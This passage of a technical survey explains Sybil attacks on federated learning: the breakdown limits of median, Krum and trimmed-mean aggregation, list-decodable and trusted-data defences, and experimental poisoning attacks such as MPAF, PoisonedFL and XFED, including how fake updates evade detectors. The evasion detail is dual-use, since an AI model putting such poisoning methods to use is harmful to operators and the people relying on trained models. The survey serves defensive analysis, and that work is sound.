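The Krum column is for a slightly modified version of Krum, whose proof holds whenever $n > 2f$. The original proof requires $n > 2f + 2$. Substituting $n = h + s$ and $f = s$ gives $h + s > 2s + 2$, so $s$ can be at most $h - 3$, or 97 Sybils against 100 honest identities.

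When there are few Sybils, the first one causes most of the damage to the median and Krum. Suppose 50 honest participants send −1 and 50 send 1, so their average is 0. A single Sybil that also sends 1 creates a majority, so both rules return 1, and the squared error equals the variance of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* reduces this problem by replacing each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it before applying the rule. With one Sybil and 100 honest identities, this lowers the proven $\kappa$ for Krum from about 6.1 to about 0.56.

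If all honest participants had the same data and computed exact gradients, $G$ would be zero and the lasting error would disappear for any number of Sybils below the limit. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that reaching the exact optimum may be impossible when honest participants' data differ. It also shows that training can still reach the optimum if the differences are mild or the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data.

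### The median, one Sybil at a time

Suppose five honest participants send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and each Sybil sends −5.

| Sybils | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −1.25 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −1.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −2.00 | −2.10 |
| 6 | −2.27 | −5.00 |

Each Sybil moves the median half a place down the sorted list. With four Sybils, the median is the lowest honest value, even if the Sybils send −5 million instead of −5. With five, the median of the ten values is halfway between −5 and 0.8, so the adversary can move it as far as it likes by sending lower values. With six, the adversary can set the median exactly.

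The four-Sybil case also shows how loose the proven bounds can be. The honest values have a variance of 0.02, and the median is off by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. With the constant included, the bound for the median allows a squared error of 2, 50 times larger. Other honest values could bring the error closer to the bound, but the bound isn't a forecast of the error an operator will see.

### Unlike data lower the limit

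A fixed limit $G^2$ on how much honest participants' gradients differ is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives an example with two honest participants who each hold one data point and together fit a model with a single parameter $\theta$. One participant's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0, so their variance is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit because $\theta$ can be any number.

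The paper therefore allows disagreement to grow with the average honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert^2$$

In the example, the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ are enough. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that under this condition no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

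$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s < \frac{h}{1+B^2}$$

With 100 honest identities, the limit is 99 Sybils if $B^2$ is 0, 49 if it is 1, 33 if it is 2 and 9 if it is 9. Up to the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to $s/(h - (1+B^2)s)$, where $h$ is the number of honest identities and $s$ is the number of Sybils. With 40 Sybils, this ratio is 0.67 if $B^2 = 0$ and 2 if $B^2 = 1$.

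The proof uses three groups of identities: $s$ whose loss rises steeply away from some distant model $z$, $h - s$ whose loss is lowest at 0 but almost flat, and $s$ whose loss rises steeply away from 0. Either steep group could be the Sybils. If the first group is Sybil, the best model for the honest participants is 0. If the third group is Sybil, the best model is close to $z$, because the flat losses of the second group have little effect. The server receives the same information in both cases. $B$ limits how much steeper one honest participant's loss can be than another's, but once $s$ reaches $h/(1+B^2)$, $z$ can be arbitrarily far from 0.

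*Robust Distributed Learning* also includes an experiment in which hostile participants join while the number of honest ones stays the same, as in a Sybil attack. Ten honest participants each held images of a single handwritten digit, and between one and nine hostile participants sent gradients with the sign reversed. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) each ran with the averaging step from *Fixing by Mixing*. All four failed consistently once the hostile share passed a quarter, which took four Sybils. A limit of a quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$, but $B$ is hard to measure, so the result doesn't confirm the formula exactly.

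If every honest loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the condition holds with $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the steepest curvature of any honest participant's loss and $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of their average loss. The Sybil limit is then $h\mu/(2L_{\max})$. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$ and there are 100 honest identities, the guarantee covers only four Sybils, even with an ideal rule. The real limit may be higher, because a smaller $B$ might also satisfy the condition.

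Sybils may also slow training. In the upper bound, the rate of convergence includes a factor of $1 - \kappa B^2$. With $B^2 = 1$, 100 honest identities and the smallest possible $\kappa$, the bound implies about 13% more rounds with ten Sybils, three times as many with 40, and about 25 times as many with 49. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues observed a slowdown in their experiments, but they leave open whether it is unavoidable.

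### Adding identities and taking over existing ones

To break the median, an adversary must add as many Sybils as there are honest identities, so it needs 100 Sybils against 100 honest identities. If it instead takes over existing identities, by impersonation or by breaking into participants' machines, it needs only 50, because each takeover also removes an honest update.

If the adversary takes over $k$ of the $h$ honest identities and adds $s$ Sybils, there are $k + s$ hostile updates and $h - k$ honest ones. The median holds as long as

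$$2k + s < h$$

Taking over an honest identity counts as much as adding two fake ones, because it also removes an honest identity. Starting from 100 honest identities, an adversary must add 100 fake ones to control half the total, but only 60 if it has stolen 20 keys. The error bound also grows faster with takeovers. With 49 hostile identities, the factor $f/(n-2f)$ is 0.96 if the adversary added them to the 100 honest ones and 24.5 if it took over 49 of the 100.

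If the server receives both a forgery and the real update and discards both, the adversary removes an honest update without adding a hostile one. Each forgery then has the same effect on the condition as adding a fake identity, so the condition becomes $k + s < h$.

If an operator prevents forgery but leaves registration open, the adversary needs 100 hostile identities instead of 50. This helps if identities are hard to obtain, but makes almost no difference if a script can register a thousand accounts in an afternoon.

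### Why planning for more attackers doesn't help

An operator can raise $f$, the number of hostile identities that the rule is designed to tolerate, but $f$ must stay below $n/2$, and each new Sybil raises $n/2$ by only a half. Suppose there are 100 honest participants and the operator resets $f$ after each registration to the highest whole number below $n/2$. With 60 Sybils, there are 160 identities and $f$ is 79, which is more than enough. With 99 Sybils, $f$ is 99, which is just enough. With 100 Sybils, there are 200 identities and $f$ is still 99, which is one too few.

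A high $f$ also weakens the guarantee when nobody attacks, because the guarantee depends on the number of attackers the rule is set to tolerate. With 100 identities, $f/(n-2f)$ is 0.125 for $f = 10$, 2 for $f = 40$ and 24.5 for $f = 49$. The guarantee weakens because the rule discards more honest updates, especially from participants with unusual data. If nine hospitals send 0 for some parameter and a tenth sends 10, the average is 1, but a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end returns 0. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi show that when participants' data differ, existing rules can fail to converge even without attackers.

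A low $f$ preserves more honest data, but fewer Sybils are needed to defeat it. With $f = 10$, a trimmed mean removes ten values from each end, so it can discard ten Sybils that all send the same extreme value. If the adversary adds an eleventh, one of those values stays in the average, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily large.

Some rules, including the median, don't use $f$, so the operator doesn't have to guess it. But Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LiD-FL* that such rules still require the hostile share to be below half.

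### Random samples of participants

Federated systems with many participants often select a random sample of them for each round. The guarantee then depends on the share of Sybils in the sample, which can be much higher than the share in the register. Suppose 30% of a large number of registered identities are Sybils and the server samples ten. The probability that at least half of the sample is hostile is

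$$\sum_{i=5}^{10} \binom{10}{i}\, 0.3^i\, 0.7^{10-i} \approx 0.15$$

In a run of 1,000 rounds, the adversary would therefore control the median about 150 times. It might need only one of those rounds, because a single arbitrary update can ruin the model unless the server limits how far the model can move at once. Krum does worse, because its proof covers at most three hostile updates out of ten, and a sample contains four or more in about 35% of rounds. If the data differ so much between participants that training fails when more than a quarter of the updates are hostile, three are too many, and a sample contains three or more in about 62% of rounds.

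Larger samples help as long as the Sybils' share of registered identities is below the rule's limit. With 100 sampled identities instead of ten, the probability that at least half the sample is hostile falls from 15% to about 0.002%, or one round in 45,000. But this protection weakens quickly as the adversary registers more Sybils. If 45% of the registered identities are Sybils, at least half of a sample of 100 is hostile in about 18% of rounds. If 60% are Sybils, a larger sample increases the probability, from about 83% with ten identities to 98% with 100.

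Sampling also reduces the resources needed to run the attack. If an adversary holds 300 of 1,000 registered identities and the server samples ten per round, the adversary has to send only about three updates per round on average. One machine can send them for whichever of the 300 accounts the server picks, so the adversary doesn't need to operate 300 participants at once.

### When honest identities are a minority

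Once Sybils match or outnumber honest identities, they can imitate honest hospitals with different patients, and no algorithm can guarantee a single good model from the updates alone. But if there are 100 honest hospitals and 200 Sybils, split into two groups of 100 that each imitate hospitals with a different patient population, the server could train one model for each of the three groups, and one of the three would be good.

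List-decodable learning makes this the goal. The algorithm returns a list of candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be good. Let $\gamma$ be the honest share of identities, $h/(h+s)$. Liu, Shan and colleagues apply the idea to federated learning, and they cite Sybil attacks as a reason why an honest majority can't be taken for granted. Their method, LiD-FL, keeps a list of $q$ models. Each round goes as follows:

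1. The server picks a model from the list at random and sends it to one randomly chosen participant.
2. The participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server adds the updated model to the list as an extra candidate.
3. Every participant votes for one of the $q + 1$ candidates. Honest participants vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server removes the candidate with the fewest votes.

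The list must have at least $\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$ models. With 100 honest identities and 300 Sybils, $\gamma$ is a quarter, so the list needs at least four. If all the honest participants vote for the same candidate, it has 100 votes. To remove it, the Sybils would have to give four other candidates at least 100 votes each, which takes 400 Sybils. With $s$ Sybils and $h$ honest identities, the minimum length is $1 + \lfloor s/h \rfloor$, so the list grows by one model each time the adversary adds as many Sybils as there are honest identities.

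Honest participants may misjudge which model is best, so the proof also requires $p^{q+1} > 1/((q+1)\gamma)$, where $p$ is the probability that an honest participant's estimate of a model's loss is close enough to the truth. With an honest share of $\gamma = 1/4$ and $q = 4$ models, $p$ must be above 0.956. With nine models, 0.913 is enough, so a list longer than the minimum tolerates more evaluation errors.

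Progress is also slow, because the best model on the list is guaranteed a chance to improve only when the server picks both that model and an honest participant. This happens with probability at least $\gamma/q$, which is one round in 16 for an honest share $\gamma$ of a quarter and a list of $q = 4$ models. The convergence proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that all participants draw their data from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover neural networks or hospitals with different patients.

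Liu, Shan and colleagues tested LiD-FL on images of handwritten characters with 35 participants, 60% of them hostile. Under the worst of six attacks, a small neural network trained with LiD-FL reached 71% accuracy, while the average, the median, the geometric median and an average that limits the size of updates all scored 1% or less. When the attackers sent random noise, however, the size-limited average did better than LiD-FL, with 78% accuracy against 71%. LiD-FL produces a list of models, and its reported accuracy is that of the best one. In practice, each participant would have to find a good model by testing the list on its own data.

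LiD-FL needs no trusted data on the server, but the server has to know a lower bound on the honest share of clients. If the adversary can create unlimited Sybils, no such bound exists. An operator who prepares for 300 Sybils with a list of four loses the guarantee when the adversary registers 400. Another mechanism therefore has to limit the number of identities, although the limit can be higher than the one the median requires.

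Other methods return a single model and rely on a small set of trusted data that the server holds. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, first remove updates that look suspicious. They then look for directions in which the remaining updates still vary a lot, because colluding Sybils that shift the average also increase the variance along the direction of the shift. In those directions, the server uses the gradient from its own data. In all others, it uses the average of the participants' updates. If the server has $c$ clean examples and each participant has $m$, the error in the estimated gradient is, up to a constant,

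$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\gamma}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much gradients vary between examples. Liu, Huang and colleagues prove that no method with the same information can do better by more than a constant factor. This formula has no breakdown point. Since $1/\sqrt{\gamma} = \sqrt{1 + s/h}$, 300 Sybils against 100 honest identities double the error, and 900 roughly triple it.

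The formula applies to an adversary that adds its updates to the honest ones, or that corrupts participants at random. If the adversary can see the honest updates and choose which to replace, the second term becomes $1/\sqrt{\gamma m}$, which is about 2.2 times as large when the honest share is 20%. Here too, targeted takeovers do more damage than additions at the same hostile share.

The result requires that all data come from the same distribution, that the attacker not know the server's clean data, and that the number of honest participants be at least roughly proportional to the number of model parameters. The last condition doesn't get harder to meet as Sybils join, but large models are far from meeting it. Even the small image classifier in the paper's experiments had about 25,000 parameters and only 500 participants. In tests with 80% hostile participants and 50 clean examples, the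 method still generally did better than earlier ones that also use clean data, but the attackers sent only random noise or reversed gradients.

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) requires a set of trial data on the server and at least one honest participant in each round. The server measures how much each update lowers the loss on the trial data, gives more weight to updates that lower it more, and ignores those that don't lower it. An identity's weight also depends on its earlier weights, so an honest participant doesn't lose its influence after one noisy update.

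For convex losses, the bound for Bant contains the ratio of all identities to honest ones, $1 + s/h$, in the term that shrinks as training continues. The terms that do not shrink depend on gradient noise, how much data differ between honest participants and how many trial examples the server has, but not on the number of Sybils. So in this proof, Sybils delay training without making the final error bound worse. A second version, AutoBant, chooses the weights that minimise the trial loss directly, which removes the ratio from the bound.

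The table applies the three guarantees to 100 honest identities. It gives rounds and errors as multiples of their values without Sybils. These figures come from the proofs, not from measurements.

| Sybils | LiD-FL: minimum list | LiD-FL: rounds | Liu, Huang and colleagues: error | Bant: rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 300 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 900 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 | 10 |
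| 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

Bant's guarantee depends on how well the trial data represent what the model should learn. A Sybil whose update lowers the trial loss gains weight, even if the update also does damage that doesn't show up on the trial data. The proof also assumes that honest participants' data are fairly similar. The proof's counterpart to $B^2$ can be at most 1/12, much less than the value of 2 that would explain the failures in the experiment with one digit per participant.

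Molodtsov and colleagues tested Bant on heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 public recordings as trial data. Its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for detecting atrial fibrillation was 0.83 without an attack. The score was 0.68 when 80% of the participants were hostile and sent the average honest update with its sign reversed and its size halved. If the operator samples participants, each sample must include at least one honest one. If 80% of a large register were Sybils and the operator sampled ten identities per round, about 11% of rounds would have no honest update unless the server contributed its own.

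## Experiments in which fake participants attack training

Experiments measure the damage that a particular attack does, whereas proofs limit what any adversary could do. Researchers simulate all the participants, honest and fake, on their own machines. They choose how many Sybils to add and compare the trained model with one trained without them. A successful attack shows that the defence can fail at that share of Sybils, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

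The simulated adversaries need different knowledge and access. Some need examples of the data they want the model to get wrong. One controls real participants and knows which aggregation rule the server uses. Those that need the least see only the model that the server sends to everyone.

### Two Sybils against ten honest participants

In 2018 Fung and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave each of ten honest participants the images of one digit and ran training for 3,000 rounds, with a server that took the plain average of the participants' updates. They then added Sybils that trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s.

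| Sybils | 1s classified correctly | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on the other digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils make up only a sixth of the twelve identities, but they outnumber the one honest participant that has any 1s. The other nine honest participants have no 1s, so they can do little to help. Similarly, if only one hospital in a network treats a rare disease, two fake hospitals could outweigh it on that disease, however many other hospitals take part.

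These Sybils didn't need to exchange any information. Each one trained like an ordinary participant, but on mislabelled images, so the jump from 36% to 96% came from their added weight in the average. The set-up favours the attacker, though, because only one honest participant holds each digit and plain averaging offers no protection.

In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh kept the ten honest participants and tested several robust rules against as many as nine Sybils. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates instead of choosing one, did especially badly, even though the experimenters gave it the exact number of Sybils. Sybils with the same images send similar updates, so a rule that favours tight clusters keeps them and discards the scattered honest ones. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as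 the number of Sybils grew.

### Other aims, including wasted effort

The 2020 paper also classifies the goals an adversary could have in using Sybils. The adversary may want to damage the model, either in general or for chosen inputs. It may also want to learn about honest participants' data, obtain the finished model without contributing anything useful, or waste everyone else's time, bandwidth or computing power.

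Sybils can also differ in how they work. They may all train on the same data, train on different data, or make up updates without data. They may act separately, share information occasionally, or coordinate in every round. They may stay throughout training to build a reputation, or leave and return under new names. Fung and colleagues found that researchers had studied only a few combinations of these behaviours, and that most known attacks used Sybils that did not coordinate.

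They also point out that more Sybils give the adversary more influence but no more information, because the server sends the same model to all of them.

Training inflation wastes honest participants' computation by prolonging training. A server often stops training when updates become small or when the error on test examples stops falling. Sybils can keep disturbing the model so that neither condition is ever met. They can also avoid attention by gradually reducing the disturbance and letting training finish when they choose.

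Fung and colleagues tested this with ten honest participants, each holding a random sample of MNIST, and five Sybils. With plain averaging, the model either didn't converge or converged only when the Sybils allowed it. The same happened under Multi-Krum when the operator configured it for two hostile identities. With that setting, Multi-Krum discards two updates, so at least three of the five Sybils remain in the average.

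The attack failed when the operator set $f$, the number of hostile identities to tolerate, higher than the number of Sybils. With 15 identities, Krum's condition $n > 2f + 2$ allows $f$ up to 6, so the operator could have stopped this attack with a valid setting. The Multi-Krum result therefore shows the effect of setting $f$ too low.

### Privacy noise as cover

Participants who use differential privacy add random noise to their updates to limit what others can infer about any one person's data. Because honest updates are then noisy, an attacker can pass off harmful changes as privacy protection. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) simulated such an attacker in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*.

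The adversary controls 20 of 100 existing participants and knows which aggregation rule the server uses. The paper calls these 20 participants Sybils, but the adversary takes over honest participants rather than adding identities. It would need to add 25 Sybils to 100 honest participants to reach the same 20% share.

The adversary adapts its noise to the aggregation rule. Against the plain average, its participants all push in the same direction. Against Krum, they send identical updates. Against the trimmed mean, they push each parameter opposite to the direction it was about to move. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also had 20 participants add ordinary random noise. The table gives the share of test images the model misclassified after 50 rounds. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives an error of about 90%.

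| Rule | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: random noise | MNIST: adapted noise | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: random noise | CIFAR-10: adapted noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 3% | 24% | 90% | 59% | 73% | 91% |
| Krum | 3% | 3% | 14% | 59% | 61% | 63% |
| Trimmed mean | 3% | 5% | 85% | 59% | 59% | 65% |

On MNIST, the trimmed mean failed almost completely when 20% of participants were hostile, far below its limit of one half. Privacy noise probably contributed by increasing the variance of the honest updates, which also increases the error that the proofs allow. The MNIST participants also held different kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, participants held similar data and the attack did much less damage, but that model got most images wrong even without an attack, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

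The noise may not hide the attack well in practice. In the default settings, the hostile participants' privacy budget implies noise about 27 times as large as the honest participants'. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger noise is easier to detect, but the rules they attacked do not check for it.

### Fake participants that know only the broadcast model

A newly registered fake participant has no real data and can't see anyone else's update. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) asked how much damage such participants could do if they knew only the model that the server sends out, and not the rule it used to combine updates. The adversary picks a bad model, such as one with random parameters. In every round, each fake participant sends an enlarged update that points from the current model towards the bad one.

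The simulations had 1,000 genuine participants. With the plain average, ten fakes reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing on all three datasets tested. The most detailed results for a robust rule come from Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. Cao and Gong used the trimmed mean and set it to remove exactly as many values from each end as there were fakes. One hundred fakes (9% of all identities) still lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, and 250 (20%) lowered it by 49.

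A rule that can discard every fake value still fails because it trims both ends. Suppose the 100 fakes all send a very high value for some parameter. The rule removes them along with the 100 lowest honest values. The remaining 900 values all come from honest participants, but their average is too high, by about 0.2 standard deviations if the honest values follow a bell curve. With 250 fakes, the rule removes a quarter of the honest values, and the error rises to about 0.4 standard deviations.

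That error is within the proven bound. A small error in each round can still ruin a model if it is always in the same direction. We also cannot tell from a bound on the gradient or the parameters how many test examples the model will get wrong.

Cao and Gong also tested two simpler attacks with the same 100 fake participants, which either sent random noise or tried to reverse the model's last change. Neither attack lowered accuracy on Purchase by more than four points under the trimmed mean. Cao and Gong suspect that the fake updates change direction between rounds and cancel out.

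Limiting the size of updates didn't solve the problem either. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the best accuracy under the trimmed mean was 85% without an attack and 68% with 100 fake participants, even at the most favourable size limit. A tighter limit weakened the fake updates but also shrank honest ones. It made little difference whether the server selected 1% of participants in each round or all of them.

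### Pushing in one direction for the whole run

A push that always has the same direction adds up over time. Over 500 rounds, 500 equal pushes move the model 500 steps if they all point the same way, but only about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ steps if their directions are random. (Honest updates pull the model back, so the real distances are shorter.)

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that MPAF loses much of its effect in this way. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, at least 35% of the parameters in a fake update reversed direction from one round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, uses the same randomly chosen direction for the whole run. If the model doesn't seem to be moving in that direction, the attacker infers that the server is filtering out the fake updates and makes them smaller. Like MPAF, PoisonedFL uses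 only the broadcast models.

The simulations had 1,200 genuine participants and usually 240 fakes, or 17% of all identities. The server selected a tenth of all identities in each round. The table gives the error rates on Purchase.

| Defence | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain average) | 9% | 99% | 99% |
| Multi-Krum | 11% | 12% | 74% |
| Median | 17% | 37% | 71% |
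| Trimmed mean | 8% | 35% | 54% |
| Limit on the size of updates | 8% | 26% | 71% |
| FLTrust, which compares updates with one from the server's own data | 21% | 23% | 67% |
| FLAME, which discards outlying updates and limits the size of the rest | 12% | 12% | 28% |
| FLCert, which trains models on separate groups and takes a majority vote | 18% | 35% | 44% |
| FLDetector, which looks for identities with erratic updates | 17% | 17% | 99% |

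FLDetector did worst because it looks for participants whose updates are inconsistent over time, and these fake participants sent very consistent updates. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, including the plain average, PoisonedFL reduced the model to roughly the accuracy of guessing or worse in 29 of 45 combinations.

Access to more information didn't make up for a lack of consistency between rounds. Xie and colleagues gave the older Fang attack access to every honest update and to the server's aggregation rule. When the server used the median on MNIST, the Fang attack raised the error from 5% to 8%, while PoisonedFL, which had neither kind of access, raised it to 86%.

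Xie and colleagues also designed two detectors to defend against their own attack. One flagged identities whose updates kept the same direction, and the other flagged nearly identical updates. Both caught the original attack, but they missed it once some random variation was added to the fake updates. The same researchers designed the detectors and the evasion, so an independent defender might do better.

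### A newer Sybil attack and a less alarming retest

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied an adversary that controls some real participants and gives each one several Sybils. The adversary uses the real participants' data to produce misleading training examples for the Sybils. By default, it controls 20 of 50 participants and adds five Sybils for each, making 120 hostile identities against 30 honest ones. The server takes the plain average, and the attack runs only during the last 50 rounds.

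Zhu and colleagues separately varied the share of controlled participants and the number of Sybils each one had, and found that the share had the larger effect. But the two tests covered very different ranges of hostile identities. Raising the share of controlled participants from 4% to 40% increases the hostile share of all identities from 20% to 80%, while raising the number of Sybils per controlled participant from five to nine increases it only from 80% to 87%. An adversary that already has 80% of the identities has little to gain from more, so the result does not show that adding Sybils matters less than taking over participants.

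*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) retested MPAF and PoisonedFL with 20% fake participants. The retest gives reason to doubt how widely the PoisonedFL results apply. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the error on MNIST in the 2024 experiments and in the retest.

| Defence | MPAF, Xie and colleagues | MPAF, Mouri and colleagues | PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, Mouri and colleagues |
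| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain average) | 88 | 85 | 88 | 84 |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 82 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 9 | 6 | 87 | 14 |
| Multi-Krum | 1 | 6 | 73 | 5 |
| FLTrust | 0 | 5 | 85 | 7 |
| FLAME | 0 | 3 | 86 | 4 |

The two groups agree that either attack ruins an undefended average and that MPAF does little on MNIST against these five defences, but their results there for PoisonedFL differ by a factor of six or more. On CIFAR-10, the results are closer under the trimmed mean, where PoisonedFL added 55 points in the original experiments and 51 in the retest, but under Multi-Krum it added 55 in the original and only 3 in the retest.

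Several differences could explain this. Mouri and colleagues mostly gave participants similar data, which makes honest updates more alike and unusual ones easier to spot. They also used different models and fewer participants, with 50 in the CIFAR-10 test. Each group was presenting its own new attack, so neither had much reason to tune a rival's carefully. PoisonedFL's success against defences other than the plain average therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so the 2024 error rates are not good evidence of how it typically performs.

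Robust rules can also work right up to their theoretical limit. In the 2026 hospital simulation by Tertulino and colleagues, they withstood attacks when Sybils were a minority of participants but failed when Sybils made up 50% or 60%.

### Weight and coordination

Extra identities give an adversary more weight and may also let it coordinate updates. Suppose $s$ Sybils each send an update of length $r$ and the server takes the plain average. The sum of their updates has length about $r\sqrt{s}$ if they point in random directions, and $rs$ if they all point the same way. Coordination therefore makes the Sybils about $\sqrt{s}$ times as effective, so an adversary with more identities gains more from it. The factor is about 10 for 100 Sybils and 2 for four.

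Krum shows the same interaction. Suppose there are 80 honest updates, all about equally far from each other, and 20 identical hostile ones, as in Jiang and colleagues' attack. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 78 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. A hostile update has 19 exact copies at distance zero, so only 59 distances add to its total, an advantage a lone attacker lacks. It can therefore be about 15% farther from the honest updates than they are from each other and still be picked. With 40 hostile copies, and Krum set to tolerate 40, it could be about 41% farther away.

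Experiments can separate the two effects by holding one fixed. Fung and colleagues change only the weight when they compare one Sybil with two, since the Sybils behave the same way in both cases. Cao and Gong also change only the weight when they go from 100 to 250 fake participants.

Jiang and colleagues kept the number of fake participants at 20 and compared random noise with coordinated noise. Under the trimmed mean on MNIST, the error was 5% with random noise and 85% with coordinated noise. The coordinated attack also used knowledge of the aggregation rule and a different amount of noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coordination.

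In both MPAF and the attack that reverses the model's last change, all the fakes send the same update within a round, so they are equally coordinated. The attacks differ mainly in whether the fakes keep to one goal from round to round. Much of the improvement in these papers' fake-participant attacks comes from this consistency, which a single hostile participant could maintain without any Sybils.

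Xie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 come closest to varying both the number of fake participants and the attack method. They raised the number of fakes from 1% to 20% of the genuine participants and ran several attacks at each step. With 60 fakes, PoisonedFL broke every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The other attacks could not match this even with 240 fakes, apart from MPAF against the limit on update size. In these tests, using a better method generally helped the attacker more than quadrupling the number of fakes. The 2026 retest supports part of this. With equal numbers of fakes on CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL added 51 points to the error under the trimmed mean and MPAF added 8, but under Multi-Krum neither added more than 6.

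Mouri and colleagues also tested attackers that don't communicate, while keeping the number of attackers fixed. In their attack, XFED, each attacker is a compromised device that knows only its own data and the models it has received. It computes an honest update, then moves in the opposite direction by an amount meant to look normal. With 20% of participants hostile, XFED raised the error on MNIST by 15 points under the trimmed mean, compared with 14 for an older attack whose participants share their updates. Under FLAME, XFED raised it by 79 points and the older attack by 34.

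The XFED attackers never communicate, but they all run the same program with the same aim. When participants have similar data, their honest updates point in similar directions, so attacks that push against those updates also point in similar directions. Much of the benefit of coordination can therefore come from a shared plan made in advance. A Sybil attacker can easily communicate between identities anyway, since one machine can run them all. XFED's attackers don't have to send identical updates, which matters to defenders because some defences, such as FoolsGold, look for suspicious similarity.

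### The number of fakes is an assumption

In each of these simulations, the researchers chose how many hostile identities the adversary had. The adversary did not have to open accounts, pass device checks or convince an operator that a fake participant was a hospital.

Cao and Gong argue that fake participants are cheap because free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer. They did not measure the cost or try to enrol emulated phones in a working system, and emulating a phone does not ensure that a server will accept it. Mouri and colleagues study compromised devices instead, partly because they consider fake participants likely to fail verification, but they did not test this. Xie and colleagues concede that both PoisonedFL and earlier attacks are harder when the participants are a few verified institutions, such as banks.

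The same percentage also means many more fakes in a larger system. Five per cent of 1,200 genuine participants is 60 fakes, but 5% of a million is 50,000. Researchers disagree about whether such numbers are realistic, and a simulation can't settle the question, because its fakes are added by changing one number in the code. Whether an adversary could get 50,000 identities accepted, or even 60, depends on how the system admits participants and how much money or effort each new identity takes.

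## Experiments with defences: comparing updates, trusted data and an identity check

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum can't be relied on once Sybils make up half of the identities, and an adversary who can add identities freely will reach that share. A defence that still works at that point needs another way to tell Sybils from honest participants. Researchers have tried comparing updates with each other, comparing them with data the server trusts, and checking who sent them.

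### How FoolsGold works

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to defend against adversaries who use Sybils to teach a model one particular error, such as reading 1s as 7s. The Sybils all push the model towards that error throughout training, while honest participants push it in different directions because they hold different data. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, and the operator doesn't have to guess how many Sybils there are.

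In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that participant $i$ has sent so far, which gives a total $H_i$. A single update depends on which examples the participant happened to draw, and much of that random variation cancels out in the total.
2. For each pair of participants, it computes the cosine similarity of their totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

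$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert \, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

3. It finds each participant's highest similarity to anyone else, $v_i$. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, because it protects honest participants who happen to resemble a Sybil.
4. It gives participant $i$ the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, then divides all the weights by the largest, so at least one participant has full weight.
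5. It replaces each weight with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + \frac{1}{2}\right)$ and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. With $\kappa = 1$, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.
6. It multiplies each update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a Sybil can't disguise itself by sending a longer or shorter copy of the same update.

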